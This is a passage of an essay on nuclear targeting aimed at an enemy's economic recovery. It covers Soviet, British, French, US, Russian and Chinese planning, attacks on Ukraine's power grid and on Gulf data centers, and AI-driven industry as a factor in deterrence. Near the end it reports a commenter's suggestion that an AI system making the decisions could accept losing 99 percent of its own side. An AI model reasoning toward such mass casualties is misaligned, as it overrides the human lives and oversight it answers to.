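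Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled nuclear war for the General Staff, told Hines that in the 1960s and 1970s the Soviets had a comprehensive plan for retaliation, which they updated every six months. Planners left out American missile silos because they assumed the silos would be empty, and targeted airfields, ports, command and communications sites, transport networks and fuel supply lines.

This is close to Lee's account and resembles the MIT group's simulated attack on American fuel and ports. If Tsygichko was right, Soviet retaliation might therefore have crippled American recovery, whether or not anyone in Moscow intended it to.

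Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, told Hines that cities were the main targets in the 1960s and 1970s. Military and economic targets were always included too, in proportions that depended on who struck first. A Soviet first strike would concentrate on missile silos, airfields, naval bases and command centers, while a retaliatory strike would hit cities. By the mid-1970s, missile crews could switch between target sets within minutes.

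The two men's accounts overlap because many ports, rail junctions and government offices are in cities. Hines thought Tsygichko might not have had access to the highest level of targeting decisions. But Danilevich gave no indication that planners tried to spare the people living near their targets.

Hines's chronology of Soviet strategy provides stronger evidence against Lee, at least for the 1960s. In the middle of that decade, Soviet planners intended to use ground bursts against 80 percent of their targets to contaminate the United States as much as possible. A nuclear explosion at ground level draws soil into the fireball, and the soil comes down as radioactive fallout. Contaminated farmland and factories would have slowed recovery, but the method was very indiscriminate.

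Soviet planners relied less on ground bursts in the early 1970s and abandoned them later in the decade, around the time Lee was making his case. This change fits his argument better, although restraint may not have been the reason for it. Soviet tests and models had indicated that an air burst was only 15 to 25 percent as effective as a ground burst against a missile silo. Planners who expected the silos to be empty had less use for ground bursts.

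Soviet planners targeted the American economy, but their accounts don't describe recovery targeting as the 1974 US guidance defined it. Tsygichko said the General Staff concentrated on how much destruction it could inflict. Danilevich described the strategic balance of the late 1970s as each side's ability to do unacceptable damage to the other under any conditions. His description is much closer to McNamara's assured destruction than to a calculation of how many years the enemy would need to rebuild.

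### Whether Soviet leaders expected to recover

US intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet hopes of recovery. In a December 1976 estimate that Hines reviewed, the DIA and the intelligence branches of the armed services judged that Soviet leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war with enough resources to dominate the postwar world. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims as winning or surviving such a war.

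Four years earlier, in a 1972 exercise, the General Staff had given Leonid Brezhnev and other Soviet leaders a much bleaker forecast. It predicted that an American first strike with 70 percent of US strategic weapons would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 percent of industrial capacity, and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their previous strength. Radiation in the European part of the country would reach lethal levels. Danilevich recalled that when Brezhnev had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked his defense minister whether this was really just an exercise.

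The predicted death toll was close to Brown's 1977 estimate for the largest SIOP attack. Under the growth formula, a country that kept 15 percent of its output would need 38 years to recover at 5 percent growth, or 19 years at 10 percent. The officers who ran the exercise would have expected a longer recovery than Boeing's estimate of two to four years. They were also far more pessimistic about their army than Sloss's review team was, which assumed that Soviet troops would have time to leave their bases.

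Danilevich wrote the summary of the 1972 results, but his superiors never circulated it because they feared it would damage morale. In later studies, analysts made the forecasts less frightening by assuming, for example, that more warheads would miss or fail to explode. Officials who saw only those studies may have been more hopeful than the original results justified.

Danilevich said, however, that planners accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s, and that they had thought Soviet advantages in some weapons might bring victory. According to Tsygichko, the General Staff had no working definition of victory but generally hoped that an undestroyed pocket, perhaps in Siberia, would be a basis for rebuilding the state. He took the food stocks and shelters as a sign that political leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war under certain circumstances. The interviews are therefore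 good evidence that informed officers expected a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the leadership had given up on recovery.

The interviews also have limits as evidence. Hines could not get useful documents from the Soviet defense ministry or Central Committee archives for the years after 1960, so he relied mainly on memories, some of them more than 30 years old. Former officers had reason to portray themselves as more cautious than they had been. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with its findings. Danilevich's account is more credible because he volunteered several things that did not flatter the General Staff, including its targeting of cities and suppression of its own forecasts.

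### How the Soviet Union protected its recovery

Soviet leaders spent decades preparing to survive an attack. According to the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), they wanted civil defense to keep the armed forces supplied, limit losses and speed recovery. They planned to protect the leadership first, then essential workers, then everyone else. A government planning for recovery might well choose these priorities, since it would need leaders to give orders and workers to run the surviving plants.

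The CIA estimated that hardened Soviet command posts had shelter space for about 110,000 leaders: some 68,000 party and government officials, 40,000 civil defense staff and 2,000 managers of key installations. Every fixed leadership shelter the CIA had identified was vulnerable to a direct hit, but the agency assumed that at least the top leaders had somewhere else to go.

The Soviet Union also prepared for its leaders dying before they could order retaliation. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used protected command missiles that could fly over the country and transmit launch orders to other missiles. Former officials disagreed about whether it ever included a working automatic trigger. Leaders would have had to enable the trigger in advance, and it would then have fired the command missiles when sensors detected a nuclear attack.

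Ordinary workers had much less protection. Shelters at key economic sites could hold 12 to 24 percent of the work force there, reaching 24 percent only if each person had half a square meter. The Soviets planned to keep one shift at work near a shelter and send the other out of the city. If half the workers left, the shelters could hold 24 to 48 percent of those who remained. In all, the CIA thought blast shelters could protect 10 to 20 percent of the people in large cities. Moscow's subway might have sheltered another 17 to 34 percent of the city's population, but the CIA did not know whether the tunnels had life-support equipment.

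Most people would have had to leave, by bus, train, truck or car, or on foot. The CIA thought moving most of the urban population would take two or three days, and up to a week for the largest cities. It had no evidence that the Soviets had ever moved people out of a large city as practice. To estimate the results, it simulated a single US retaliatory attack on military and economic targets after a Soviet first strike.

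| Time to prepare | Soviet dead and injured in the first month |
|---|---|
| A few hours or less | Well over 100 million |
| Two to three days | Less than half as many |
| A week or more | Low tens of millions |

About half of the casualties in the most favorable case would be deaths, and more than half in the worst case. The CIA warned that several of its assumptions favored the Soviets. One was that US forces would stay on everyday alert while the Soviets spent a week emptying their cities. The United States would probably notice the evacuation and raise its alert level, which would allow a larger attack. An attack that lasted longer or caught people on the roads would also kill more people.

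Soviet guidance called for spreading new industry around the country, but the CIA found that this had hardly happened. Builders often put new plants beside old ones and filled open ground at fuel depots with more tanks, so industry was becoming more concentrated, contrary to Boeing's description. The CIA also found little evidence that the Soviets were strengthening factory buildings. The Soviets put more effort into plans for shutting equipment down quickly, which could prevent fires and other secondary damage. Even a week's preparation would do little to reduce the immediate blast damage to industry.

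The result would have been a country with many surviving workers and few working factories. How much those workers would help recovery depends on how well labor can replace capital. Suppose a country of 260 million people loses 70 percent of its industrial capital, and all casualties are lost to the work force. Under the illustrative production function from the section on recovery models, with exponents of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labor, 100 million casualties would leave about half of prewar output, and 20 million would leave about two-thirds. At 5 percent growth, recovery would take 14 years in the first case and eight in the second. But if production requires capital and labor in fixed proportions, output would fall to 30 percent of its prewar level in both cases and recovery would take 24 years, so evacuation would save tens of millions of people without shortening the recovery.

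The CIA thought that if the Soviets had several weeks to stockpile food and fuel before an attack, they could probably feed the survivors immediately afterward, though distributing supplies would be a critical problem. Petroleum products and coal would last about a month at normal rates of use. Undamaged factories might have materials for several weeks of production, and later production would depend on transport and electricity. The CIA did not estimate how long recovery itself would take.

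Civil defense was fairly cheap for the Soviet Union. The CIA could estimate costs only for full-time staff, military civil defense units and shelter construction, which together came to about 400 million rubles in 1976, or less than 1 percent of Soviet defense spending. It is hard to treat the program as proof that leaders expected to win, because a government that thought survival unlikely might still spend that much to improve its chances.

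The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) differed most from earlier assessments in what it reported about the leadership. It counted about 179,000 officials whom the Soviets most wanted to protect and more than 1,000 wartime sites outside the cities, and it described an enormous system of deep underground complexes in Moscow, some with their own subway lines. Shelters for the public had barely kept up with population growth. In 1978 the CIA had expected them to hold 15 to 30 percent of city dwellers by 1985, but its estimate for 1984 was 11.2 percent. The later figure includes smaller towns, which had fewer shelters, so the shortfall was smaller than it looks.

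Soviet officials disagreed about the program's value. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until 1984, had wanted to cut spending on civil defense to pay for modern weapons. In 1986, most American agencies thought the Soviets believed civil defense gave them an advantage over the United States, but the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no sign that the Soviets expected more than a marginal benefit.

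### Britain: Moscow or other cities

Britain had too few weapons to come close to the American criterion of destroying 70 percent of the Soviet war-supporting economy. In 1958 the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force agreed on a joint plan that gave British bombers 106 targets, consisting of 69 cities, 17 bomber airfields and 20 air-defense sites. Attacking airfields and air defenses made sense as part of a much larger American attack, but if Britain had to fight alone, it planned to concentrate on Soviet centers of government and population.

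The choice became harder after submarines became Britain's main nuclear force in 1969. Britain had four, each with 16 Polaris missiles, but could count on having only one at sea at all times. Each missile carried three warheads that fell around a single target, so one submarine could attack at most 16 places.

British planners wanted to be sure they could destroy Moscow, a standard officials called the Moscow criterion. Only about 3 percent of the Soviet population lived there, but they included the party leadership and the officials who planned and directed the national economy. Moscow was probably the most damaging single target available to a country with few warheads.

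Moscow was also the only Soviet city with a missile defense. The Soviets installed 64 interceptors around it, and one British submarine carried only 48 warheads, so a submarine might use all its missiles against Moscow and still fail to destroy it. Britain responded with Chevaline, a secret program that replaced one of each missile's three warheads with decoys and other equipment for getting past the defenses. It cost about £1 billion and entered service in 1982. Britain thus cut each submarine's warheads by a third, to 32, to keep its threat to Moscow credible.

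In 1978 officials under Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office considered what a future British force should be able to destroy. They described four possibilities:

- The main organs of Soviet government, including command bunkers in and around Moscow.
- Moscow and several other large cities, with enough damage to stop them functioning.
- Leningrad and about nine other large cities, damaged to the same level, with Moscow left out.
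- About 30 targets outside Moscow, with serious damage that might not stop each city functioning.

British analysts called the higher level of damage "breakdown," meaning that a city's survivors would be so occupied with staying alive that they could contribute little to the rest of the country. For studying recovery, this measure is more useful than destroyed floor space because it accounts for what people can still do. But it describes a city's condition soon after an attack, and British planners did not have to estimate how long that condition would last.

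Leaving Moscow off the target list would have let Britain avoid the interceptors and buy a simpler force. David Owen, the foreign secretary, favored cruise missiles on submarines and thought the prospect of about a million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter an attack. If Moscow were spared, however, the central government would survive to direct the war and the rebuilding. Attacking the government directly was the most demanding choice because its leaders had so many bunkers.

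In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government chose the American Trident missile, which could carry more warheads and aim them at separate targets. The government said the missile's purpose was to threaten key aspects of Soviet state power, but did not publicly commit to any one set of targets. With more warheads, Britain would no longer have to choose so strictly between attacking Moscow and attacking other targets.

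### France: from cities to the structure of the state

French strategists argued that a weaker country could deter a stronger one if it could inflict more damage than its own conquest was worth. Under Charles de Gaulle, this meant threatening Soviet cities. France's first nuclear force, operational from 1964, consisted of Mirage IV bombers that carried one bomb each. Some would probably have been shot down or otherwise failed to reach their targets.

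Cities suited France's small nuclear force because they were large and could not move, and a bomb that missed by a kilometer would still do enormous damage. Destroying Soviet missile silos would have required many more weapons and much greater accuracy. Even a fairly successful attack on them would have left enough Soviet missiles to destroy France.

France added land-based missiles and submarines in the early 1970s, but each missile still had only one warhead. Later in the decade, under President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, planners began to judge an attack by the damage to the Soviet Union's economic and administrative structure rather than mainly by the number of people it would kill. Government offices and major industries were concentrated in cities, so the new criterion would not have spared their residents, but it gave planners a reason to choose one city over another of the same size,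 or to move an aim point from a residential district to an industrial one.

Soviet civil defense may have encouraged the change. If the Soviets evacuated their cities, a French attack might kill far fewer people than planned, but the ministries, power stations and factories would still be there to hit. The size of the French force also affected the choice of targets. When a submarine carried 16 warheads, planners needed targets whose loss would hurt the whole country. From 1985, new missiles with six warheads each allowed one submarine to carry 96, enough to cover a much wider range of economic and administrative sites.

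The French criterion resembled the 1974 American one in its choice of targets, but France could not destroy enough Soviet industry to keep the Soviet Union weak for decades. If a French attack destroyed 15 percent of Soviet output, for example, the growth formula implies that output would recover in about three years at 5 percent growth. To delay recovery longer, the attack would have to destroy a bottleneck or kill the officials who managed the economy.

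Even a short delay could have mattered to Soviet leaders if the United States had stayed out of the war. According to Hines, a Soviet study that began in 1979 put Soviet output at about 40 percent of the American level, with the gap widening. In a war with France alone, the Soviet Union could have won and still fallen further behind the United States.

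## 1990 to 2026: industry and infrastructure as targets after the Cold War

The US target list had been growing for most of four decades when Soviet control of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989. Over the next two years the Pentagon cut the list by more than a third. Delaying an enemy's recovery did not return as a stated US aim, but some analysts who wanted a much smaller arsenal proposed aiming part of it at power grids, refineries and railroads.

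### The target review of 1989 to 1991

The Pentagon's review took two years. In the spring of 1991 it proposed dropping up to 2,000 or more sites from the target list, according to the Los Angeles Times' editorial *Dr. Strangelove Takes a Break*. Some were in East European countries that had regained their independence, and many others were Soviet sites of only modest military significance.

General Lee Butler, then commander of SAC, said the East European targets had already been removed from the current war plan and the next one would include other changes. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reports that the number of SIOP targets had fallen only twice before in 45 years, and never by as much. After those earlier cuts, planners had quickly found new targets each time weapons improved.

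By January 1992 the target list was more than a third shorter than in 1989. The Los Angeles Times (1992) attributed a cut of about 10 percent to the Soviet army's withdrawal from Eastern Europe and the end of the Warsaw Pact. The rest, more than two-thirds of the reduction, came from planners reading presidential guidance more realistically and recognizing that nuclear explosions do damage well beyond their immediate blast. This suggests that the Cold War list had been much longer than the guidance required.

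Counting wider effects such as fire and fallout would have mattered especially for industry. Factories often stand close together, so a planner who included those effects would need fewer aim points to disable the same district.

According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020), planners had interpreted the requirement to defeat a Soviet tank army as covering the tanks, the factory that made them, the steel mill that supplied the factory, the plant that processed the ore and the mine it came from. Losing the mine could hardly affect a war of a few weeks but could affect rebuilding, so planners may have kept some recovery targets under a military heading after the stated aim had changed.

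Kaplan gives much of the credit for the review to Franklin Miller, a civilian official under Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney, while the Los Angeles Times reported that military leaders had asked for it. Neither account gives the number of economic targets that planners removed.

Strategic Command replaced SAC in 1992 and took over the war plan. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) argues that the new command used its targeting expertise to contain proposals for deeper disarmament during a 1994 policy review. Few people in the White House or Congress had read the plan, and fewer understood how planners turned a president's guidance into numbers of warheads. Outsiders therefore had little way to check that step, which had produced most of the 1991 cut.

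### Proposals to aim at grids, refineries and transport

In *What Are Nuclear Weapons For* (Arms Control Association, 2007), physicist Sidney Drell and former diplomat James Goodby proposed a US force of 500 deployed strategic warheads. They estimated that Russia would have 200 to 300 military and leadership targets if it made similar cuts. The extra warheads would allow for unreliable weapons, targets that needed more than one warhead, and surprises.

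Drell and Goodby also wanted a "responsive force" of 400 to 500 warheads that the United States would not keep deployed. The United States could bring some of them into service in a fast-moving crisis, and the rest over a year or more if relations with Russia deteriorated. This force would be enough to cover about 200 more Russian sites, "for example, those affecting industrial recovery." They listed the main nodes of the power grid, the air, road and rail networks, and major industrial plants.

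Slow-to-deploy weapons suited these targets because a power station cannot move or fire first. By these figures, there were enough warheads for two to two and a half per site. At the odds used in the earlier damage expectancy example, two warheads per site would leave about 20 of the 200 sites standing on average.

The 500-warhead force that Drell and Goodby proposed was small by Cold War standards. Even at half a megaton per warhead, it would carry only 250 megatons. In the 1970s, Paul Nitze had argued that the United States needed about 3,000 deliverable megatons in reserve to hold the Soviet population hostage. Drell and Goodby did not calculate how long an attack by their proposed force would delay Russian recovery. They hoped the United States could soon abandon such targets, which they saw as remnants of assured destruction.

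Several other proposals gave infrastructure a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists and Natural Resources Defense Council (2009) published a plan for minimal deterrence, in which a small force deters nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, by the nuclear disarmament group Global Zero, proposed targeting leadership sites and the economic base of a state's power and wealth. Its targets included banking networks, refineries, metal works, power plants and the pipelines and ports that oil exporters depend on.

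Global Zero estimated that conventional weapons or cyberattacks could disable 30 to 50 percent of these economic targets. It also argued that attacks on them would not be urgent, which would reduce the pressure to fire early. In these respects, planning to strike economic targets is safer than planning to strike missile silos, which lose their value as targets once their missiles have been launched.

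Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, objected to this approach in *Why US Nuclear Force Numbers Matter* (2016). He quoted the passage on industrial recovery as an example of minimum deterrence and argued that nobody can know how many weapons will deter every opponent in every crisis. Some leaders might value their armies and their hold on power more than their factories. If deterrence failed, an attack on Russian or Chinese society would probably bring the same kind of attack on the United States. Payne also called threats to kill noncombatants on a massive scale immoral and doubted that allies or enemies would believe them. He wanted forces large and varied enough to survive a surprise attack.

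Sloss's review team had made some of these points in 1978. Payne's argument is weaker against Drell and Goodby than against a force aimed only at society, because they would have kept 500 deployed warheads for military and leadership targets. A president would not have had to choose between striking the power grid and doing nothing. Payne's objection to their numbers is stronger. Drell and Goodby could count the Russian sites, but that count does not establish how much damage would deter a Russian leader or how long the damage would last.

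### The law of war and US guidance since 2013

During the Cold War, the US government maintained that Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, did not apply to nuclear weapons. The protocol codifies three principles. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and precaution requires care to reduce civilian harm. Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner write in *Law and Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021) that the Obama administration declared without qualification in 2013 that these principles applied to all its nuclear plans.

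The Pentagon's 2013 summary said that the United States would not intentionally target "civilian populations or civilian objects." The 1974 guidance had exempted only the population. The phrase "civilian objects" matters most for recovery targeting because it can cover a factory even when no one is inside.

The rule still leaves room for some economic targets. Fetter and Glaser (2022), in *Legal, but Lethal*, point out that refineries, power grids and communication networks are civilian objects but are also essential to military operations. Planners might justify striking them on that basis, although the collapse of services would kill many civilians and make the attack hard to defend as proportionate. The justification is also much stronger for a refinery that fuels an army in the field than for a machine-tool plant whose loss would be felt ten years later, because keeping a country poor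 after the war would be hard to present as a military advantage.

Steve Fetter and Charles Glaser doubt that the law gives good guidance on nuclear strategy. They worry that an enemy could test the United States by destroying one American refinery or part of the American power grid. If the United States answered only with a small attack on military forces, the enemy might destroy more infrastructure, knowing that US rules forbade a reply in kind. Some lawyers would permit such a reply as a "belligerent reprisal," an otherwise illegal act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Sagan and Weiner reject that exception.

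Fetter and Glaser also argue that banning attacks on society encourages the United States to build more weapons for attacking enemy nuclear forces, and that an enemy that fears losing its forces has a reason to use them early. Fetter and Glaser prefer a range of options for attacking society, starting with isolated pieces of infrastructure. They respond to Payne's point about leaders who care mainly for their armies by arguing that a surviving army is of little use to the ruler of a ruined country.

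The 2013 US guidance called for "significant counterforce capabilities" and did not rely on a "counter-value" or "minimum deterrence" strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. President Biden issued new guidance in 2024, the fourth revision since the end of the Cold War according to *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump* (Mount and Kristensen, 2024). The Department of Defense's public account of the 2024 guidance, *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), repeats the rejection of a counter-value strategy and the commitment to the law of war.

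The 2024 report directs planners to hold at risk, "first and foremost," what adversaries value most. It also requires forces that can deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, and calls for ending any conflict at the lowest possible level of damage. It does not mention the enemy's economic recovery. The public report does not specify what each adversary values most, so classified plans could still target some industry on that basis.

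As of early December 2026, this was still the latest public account of US employment guidance, but the Trump administration was revising the policy. In August, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, outlined a review that would give presidents more limited nuclear options, probably including more short-range weapons. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes him as wanting a plausible plan that does not end with "we blow up the world." Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026) reports that Colby told the Senate in September that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options.

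NBC News reported that the review may also give less weight to damage limitation. Colby came close to accepting that the United States and China are each vulnerable to the other, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). A similar judgment about the Soviet Union had led the Foster panel to choose recovery targeting as the plan in case limited options failed to stop a war. The officials who described the 2026 review said little about what the United States would do in that case.

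### Russian and Chinese targeting

Russian military writers have been more open about economic targets. In the 1990s, when Russia's conventional forces were weak, some writers began to describe limited strikes that would persuade an enemy to stop fighting. Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, analysts at the US research organization CNA, reviewed this literature in 2020. They found that many Russian writers distinguish "unacceptable damage," which an all-out nuclear attack would cause, from a smaller "deterrent damage," which varies with the opponent.

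The attacker would inflict the smaller kind of damage in increments, first with conventional missiles and then with nuclear weapons if necessary. Suitable targets include non-nuclear power stations, bridges, ports, arms plants and communications. Authors generally favor targets whose loss would hurt the economy or frighten the public without causing mass deaths, because too much damage could provoke the retaliation the strike was meant to prevent.

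The targets in the Russian argument are similar to those on the 1956 SAC list, but the purpose is different. Destroying a bridge or power station is meant to do immediate harm and to threaten more. If the enemy repaired it a year after accepting terms, the strike would still have succeeded, whereas a strike meant to prevent recovery would have failed.

Official documents partly support this account. Russia's 2017 naval policy tasks the fleet with destroying an enemy's "military and economic potential" by striking vital facilities from the sea. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported on secret Russian planning papers from 2013 and 2014 that listed 160 possible targets in Japan and South Korea. About half were military, and the others included power plants, refineries, tunnels, bridges and a steelworks.

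Those papers are better evidence than a journal article, because officers wrote them for planning. But they were a decade old when the newspaper described them, and they concerned conventional missiles. Russia's current list of nuclear targets is secret. Its public nuclear policy, revised in November 2024, still relies on the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation.

Less is known about China. Chinese military textbooks describe retaliating against a mixture of political and economic centers, military bases, command posts and transport hubs, and emphasize the psychological shock. For a long time China had few weapons for more selective attacks. In 2007 Drell and Goodby counted only about two dozen Chinese missiles able to reach US territory, each with one warhead. A country with such a small force, like France in the 1960s, would gain the most by attacking cities.

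China has since built hundreds of missile silos, and the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. It could now target many economic sites as well as cities, or aim more of its warheads at US weapons. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has not published a target list or any standard for the damage it wants to inflict. It is unclear from the textbooks whether Chinese planners have considered how long the United States would take to recover.

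### Attacks on Ukraine's power system

Russia's war against Ukraine provides much better evidence about repair under attack than the bombing campaigns of World War II, because the targets belong to a modern electricity network. Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of available generating capacity before the February 2022 invasion. By the end of April 2023 it had about 18, according to an assessment by the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank. Part of the loss was the six-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia had captured. Russian strikes had also damaged or destroyed 42 of the 94 most important high-voltage transformers in government-held territory.

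Ukrainian crews repaired enough of the power grid for the country to resume electricity exports in April 2023. In spring 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power stations, which take longer to repair than substations, and Ukraine lost more than nine gigawatts of generating capacity in about three months. That September the International Energy Agency reported that over two-thirds of prewar generating capacity was out of use and warned of a winter shortfall of up to six gigawatts, about a third of peak demand.

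Workers restored some of the lost capacity before the winter, and European grid operators raised the limit on Ukraine's electricity imports to 2.1 gigawatts in December. Heavy attacks resumed in October 2025. In January 2026, after long blackouts in freezing weather, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the system could meet only about 60 percent of demand. These figures aren't directly comparable, since some measure capacity and others measure supply against demand, but together they show that Ukraine repaired a great deal each year without getting back to its prewar level.

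If an attacker disables half of the working capacity every winter and crews restore half of whatever is broken every summer, capacity settles into a cycle between two-thirds of its original level before each winter and one-third after it. If crews can restore only a quarter of the broken capacity each year, the cycle runs between 40 and 20 percent. The recovery formula gives no finite answer in either case because the attacks never stop. Keeping capacity this low requires a steady supply of weapons, which was the difficulty with using the US secure reserve force against rebuilding.

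Even so, Ukraine's output did not fall in proportion to its electricity supply. Its economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2023, after shrinking by nearly 30 percent in 2022. Factories bought generators, households lived with scheduled power cuts, and demand had already dropped because millions of people had left and much heavy industry lay in occupied areas. This counts against a strict fixed-proportions model and fits the Office of Technology Assessment's expectation that a government would choose which uses to give up. Foreign aid complicates the comparison, since it paid for a large share of Ukraine's budget and many of its spare parts.

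That aid is the main reason to be careful in applying Ukraine's experience to nuclear war. Ukraine's undamaged neighbors sent it transformers and electricity. Its repair crews survived and could reach most sites within hours. A missile or drone might wreck a transformer yard and leave the turbines standing a few hundred meters away, while a nuclear weapon would destroy both and kill the staff. Russia also left Ukraine's remaining reactors largely intact, and they supplied more than half of the country's electricity. A nuclear attacker trying to prevent recovery would have no reason to spare them unless it feared radioactive contamination.

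The Ukrainian case may be harsher in one respect than the aftermath of a nuclear exchange, because Russia attacked for years and often struck plants again just after workers had repaired them. Survivors of an exchange that destroyed most of both sides' weapons might have longer between attacks.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iranian drones attacked American-owned data centers in the Gulf. The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes a barrage against some of the region's newest high-value targets. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that in March the strikes damaged two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services.

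Iran's semi-official Fars news agency linked the Bahrain strike to the data centers' supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work. That wartime military reason does not indicate that Iran wanted to delay anyone's economic recovery, although attacking expensive American property also put pressure on the Gulf states that hosted it.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one zone. On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that damage to several zones effectively took the whole Bahrain region offline. Some customers in both countries lost data permanently, according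 to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

The length of the outage is poor evidence of how fast a company could rebuild a data center if it had to. Amazon had the money, since it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but it could move customers to other regions and had little reason to hurry new equipment into a place that Iran might strike again. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the company gave no date for recovery. A government that depended on the damaged sites would have tried to restore them sooner.

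The danger of another attack also affected buildings that Iran had not hit. Emirati leaders had planned a five-gigawatt data center complex in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its first tenant, but by mid-September OpenAI had not signed a lease, according to the Hindustan Times. The strikes may have been only one cause of the delay, but they gave investors a new risk to consider, as a secure reserve force might.

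The Emirates has considered putting data centers underground, an idea similar to Kahn's underground factories. Burial would protect the computers from drones, but they would still need electricity and cooling from equipment at the surface. Customers' best protection in 2026 was a copy of their data in another country. In a nuclear war, the attacker could strike the other sites too, so copies would help much less unless some were in countries that stayed out of the war.

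## 2024 to 2026: would rivals of an AI leader aim at its means of rebuilding?

If software and robots did most of a country's work, the country might recover from a nuclear attack by restoring the software from copies and having the surviving robots build more. Nuclear retaliation would then do the country less lasting harm, so it might be harder to deter. Its rivals could respond by aiming at whatever it needed for rebuilding, as the United States tried to do to the Soviet Union in 1974.

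### Recovery-based damage limitation

No country had such an economy in 2026. The argument about how one would affect nuclear deterrence has four steps:

1. AI and robots take over nearly all the work of making things, including more robots and factories, and industry comes to double in size within a year or less.
2. A country with this kind of industry can replace what a nuclear attack destroys within a few years, or even months.
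3. Retaliation therefore costs the country much less than it would cost an ordinary economy.
4. A government with less to lose from retaliation takes bigger risks. It might start a nuclear war or, more plausibly, make demands that it would not otherwise dare to make.

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue for the first step. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. At first AI would direct human workers, and then robots would replace them. Eventually nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machinery, might let the amount of physical labor double in days. On the website of Forethought, the research organization that published the paper, they add that this growth would start later and go more slowly than the growth in AI's intellectual abilities, partly because data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

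The effect on recovery is easiest to see if the growth formula uses the doubling time *D* instead of the growth rate:

T = D × log₂(1 / s).

An economy that keeps 30 percent of its capacity must double about 1.7 times to return to its prewar level. At 5 percent growth, a doubling takes about 14 years, so recovery takes about 24 years. If industry doubles every year, recovery takes about 21 months.

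The second step also requires skills to survive. Boeing's analysts thought in the 1970s that losing workers would delay recovery much more than losing machines. Software that can run a refinery could exist in hundreds of places, so an attack would be unlikely to destroy every copy. Hunger and low morale, which did much of the damage in the MIT group's simulations, would not stop robots from working. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, makes the more modest claim in a footnote that a nuclear war would set the world economy back considerably but would not erase most technological progress.

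A commenter on another online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, combined several of these steps. The commenter wrote that a country could disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost AI systems from backups after the war, making it much less sensitive to a second strike. An AI system making the decisions could accept the loss of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition. Recovering from such a loss requires 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years if industry doubled every year, but more than 90 years at 5 percent annual growth.

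Part of this reasoning is old, since Kahn already treated recovery time as one measure of a war's outcome and listed it in a table alongside the number of dead. Automated industry would make his recovery times much shorter without changing the number of dead.

The second step is less certain than the formula implies, because it requires growth to restart at its old rate almost immediately, with power, chips and materials all available in the right proportions. Without electricity or replacement chips, the surviving robots would be idle, like the undamaged factories in the models of a fuel shortage.

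The third step depends on what other countries are doing. Suppose industry doubles every year in both the leader and a country that stays out of the war, but the second country is a year behind, with half the leader's output. If the leader loses 70 percent of its industry, its output drops to three-fifths of the other country's. The leader regains its old output in 21 months, but it never regains first place if both countries keep growing at the same rate.

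Fast growth therefore protects a leader's rank only if its lead is very large or nobody else is growing as fast. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson 2025) explores how the leading AI country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) A country that far ahead could lose 90 percent of its industry and still produce about ten times as much as the rest of the world.

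### The wider debate on AI and deterrence

Most writers on AI and nuclear weapons ask whether an AI leader could prevent retaliation rather than whether it could recover from it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on global problems, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways a leader could prevent retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build defenses good enough to stop the missiles that survive an attack.

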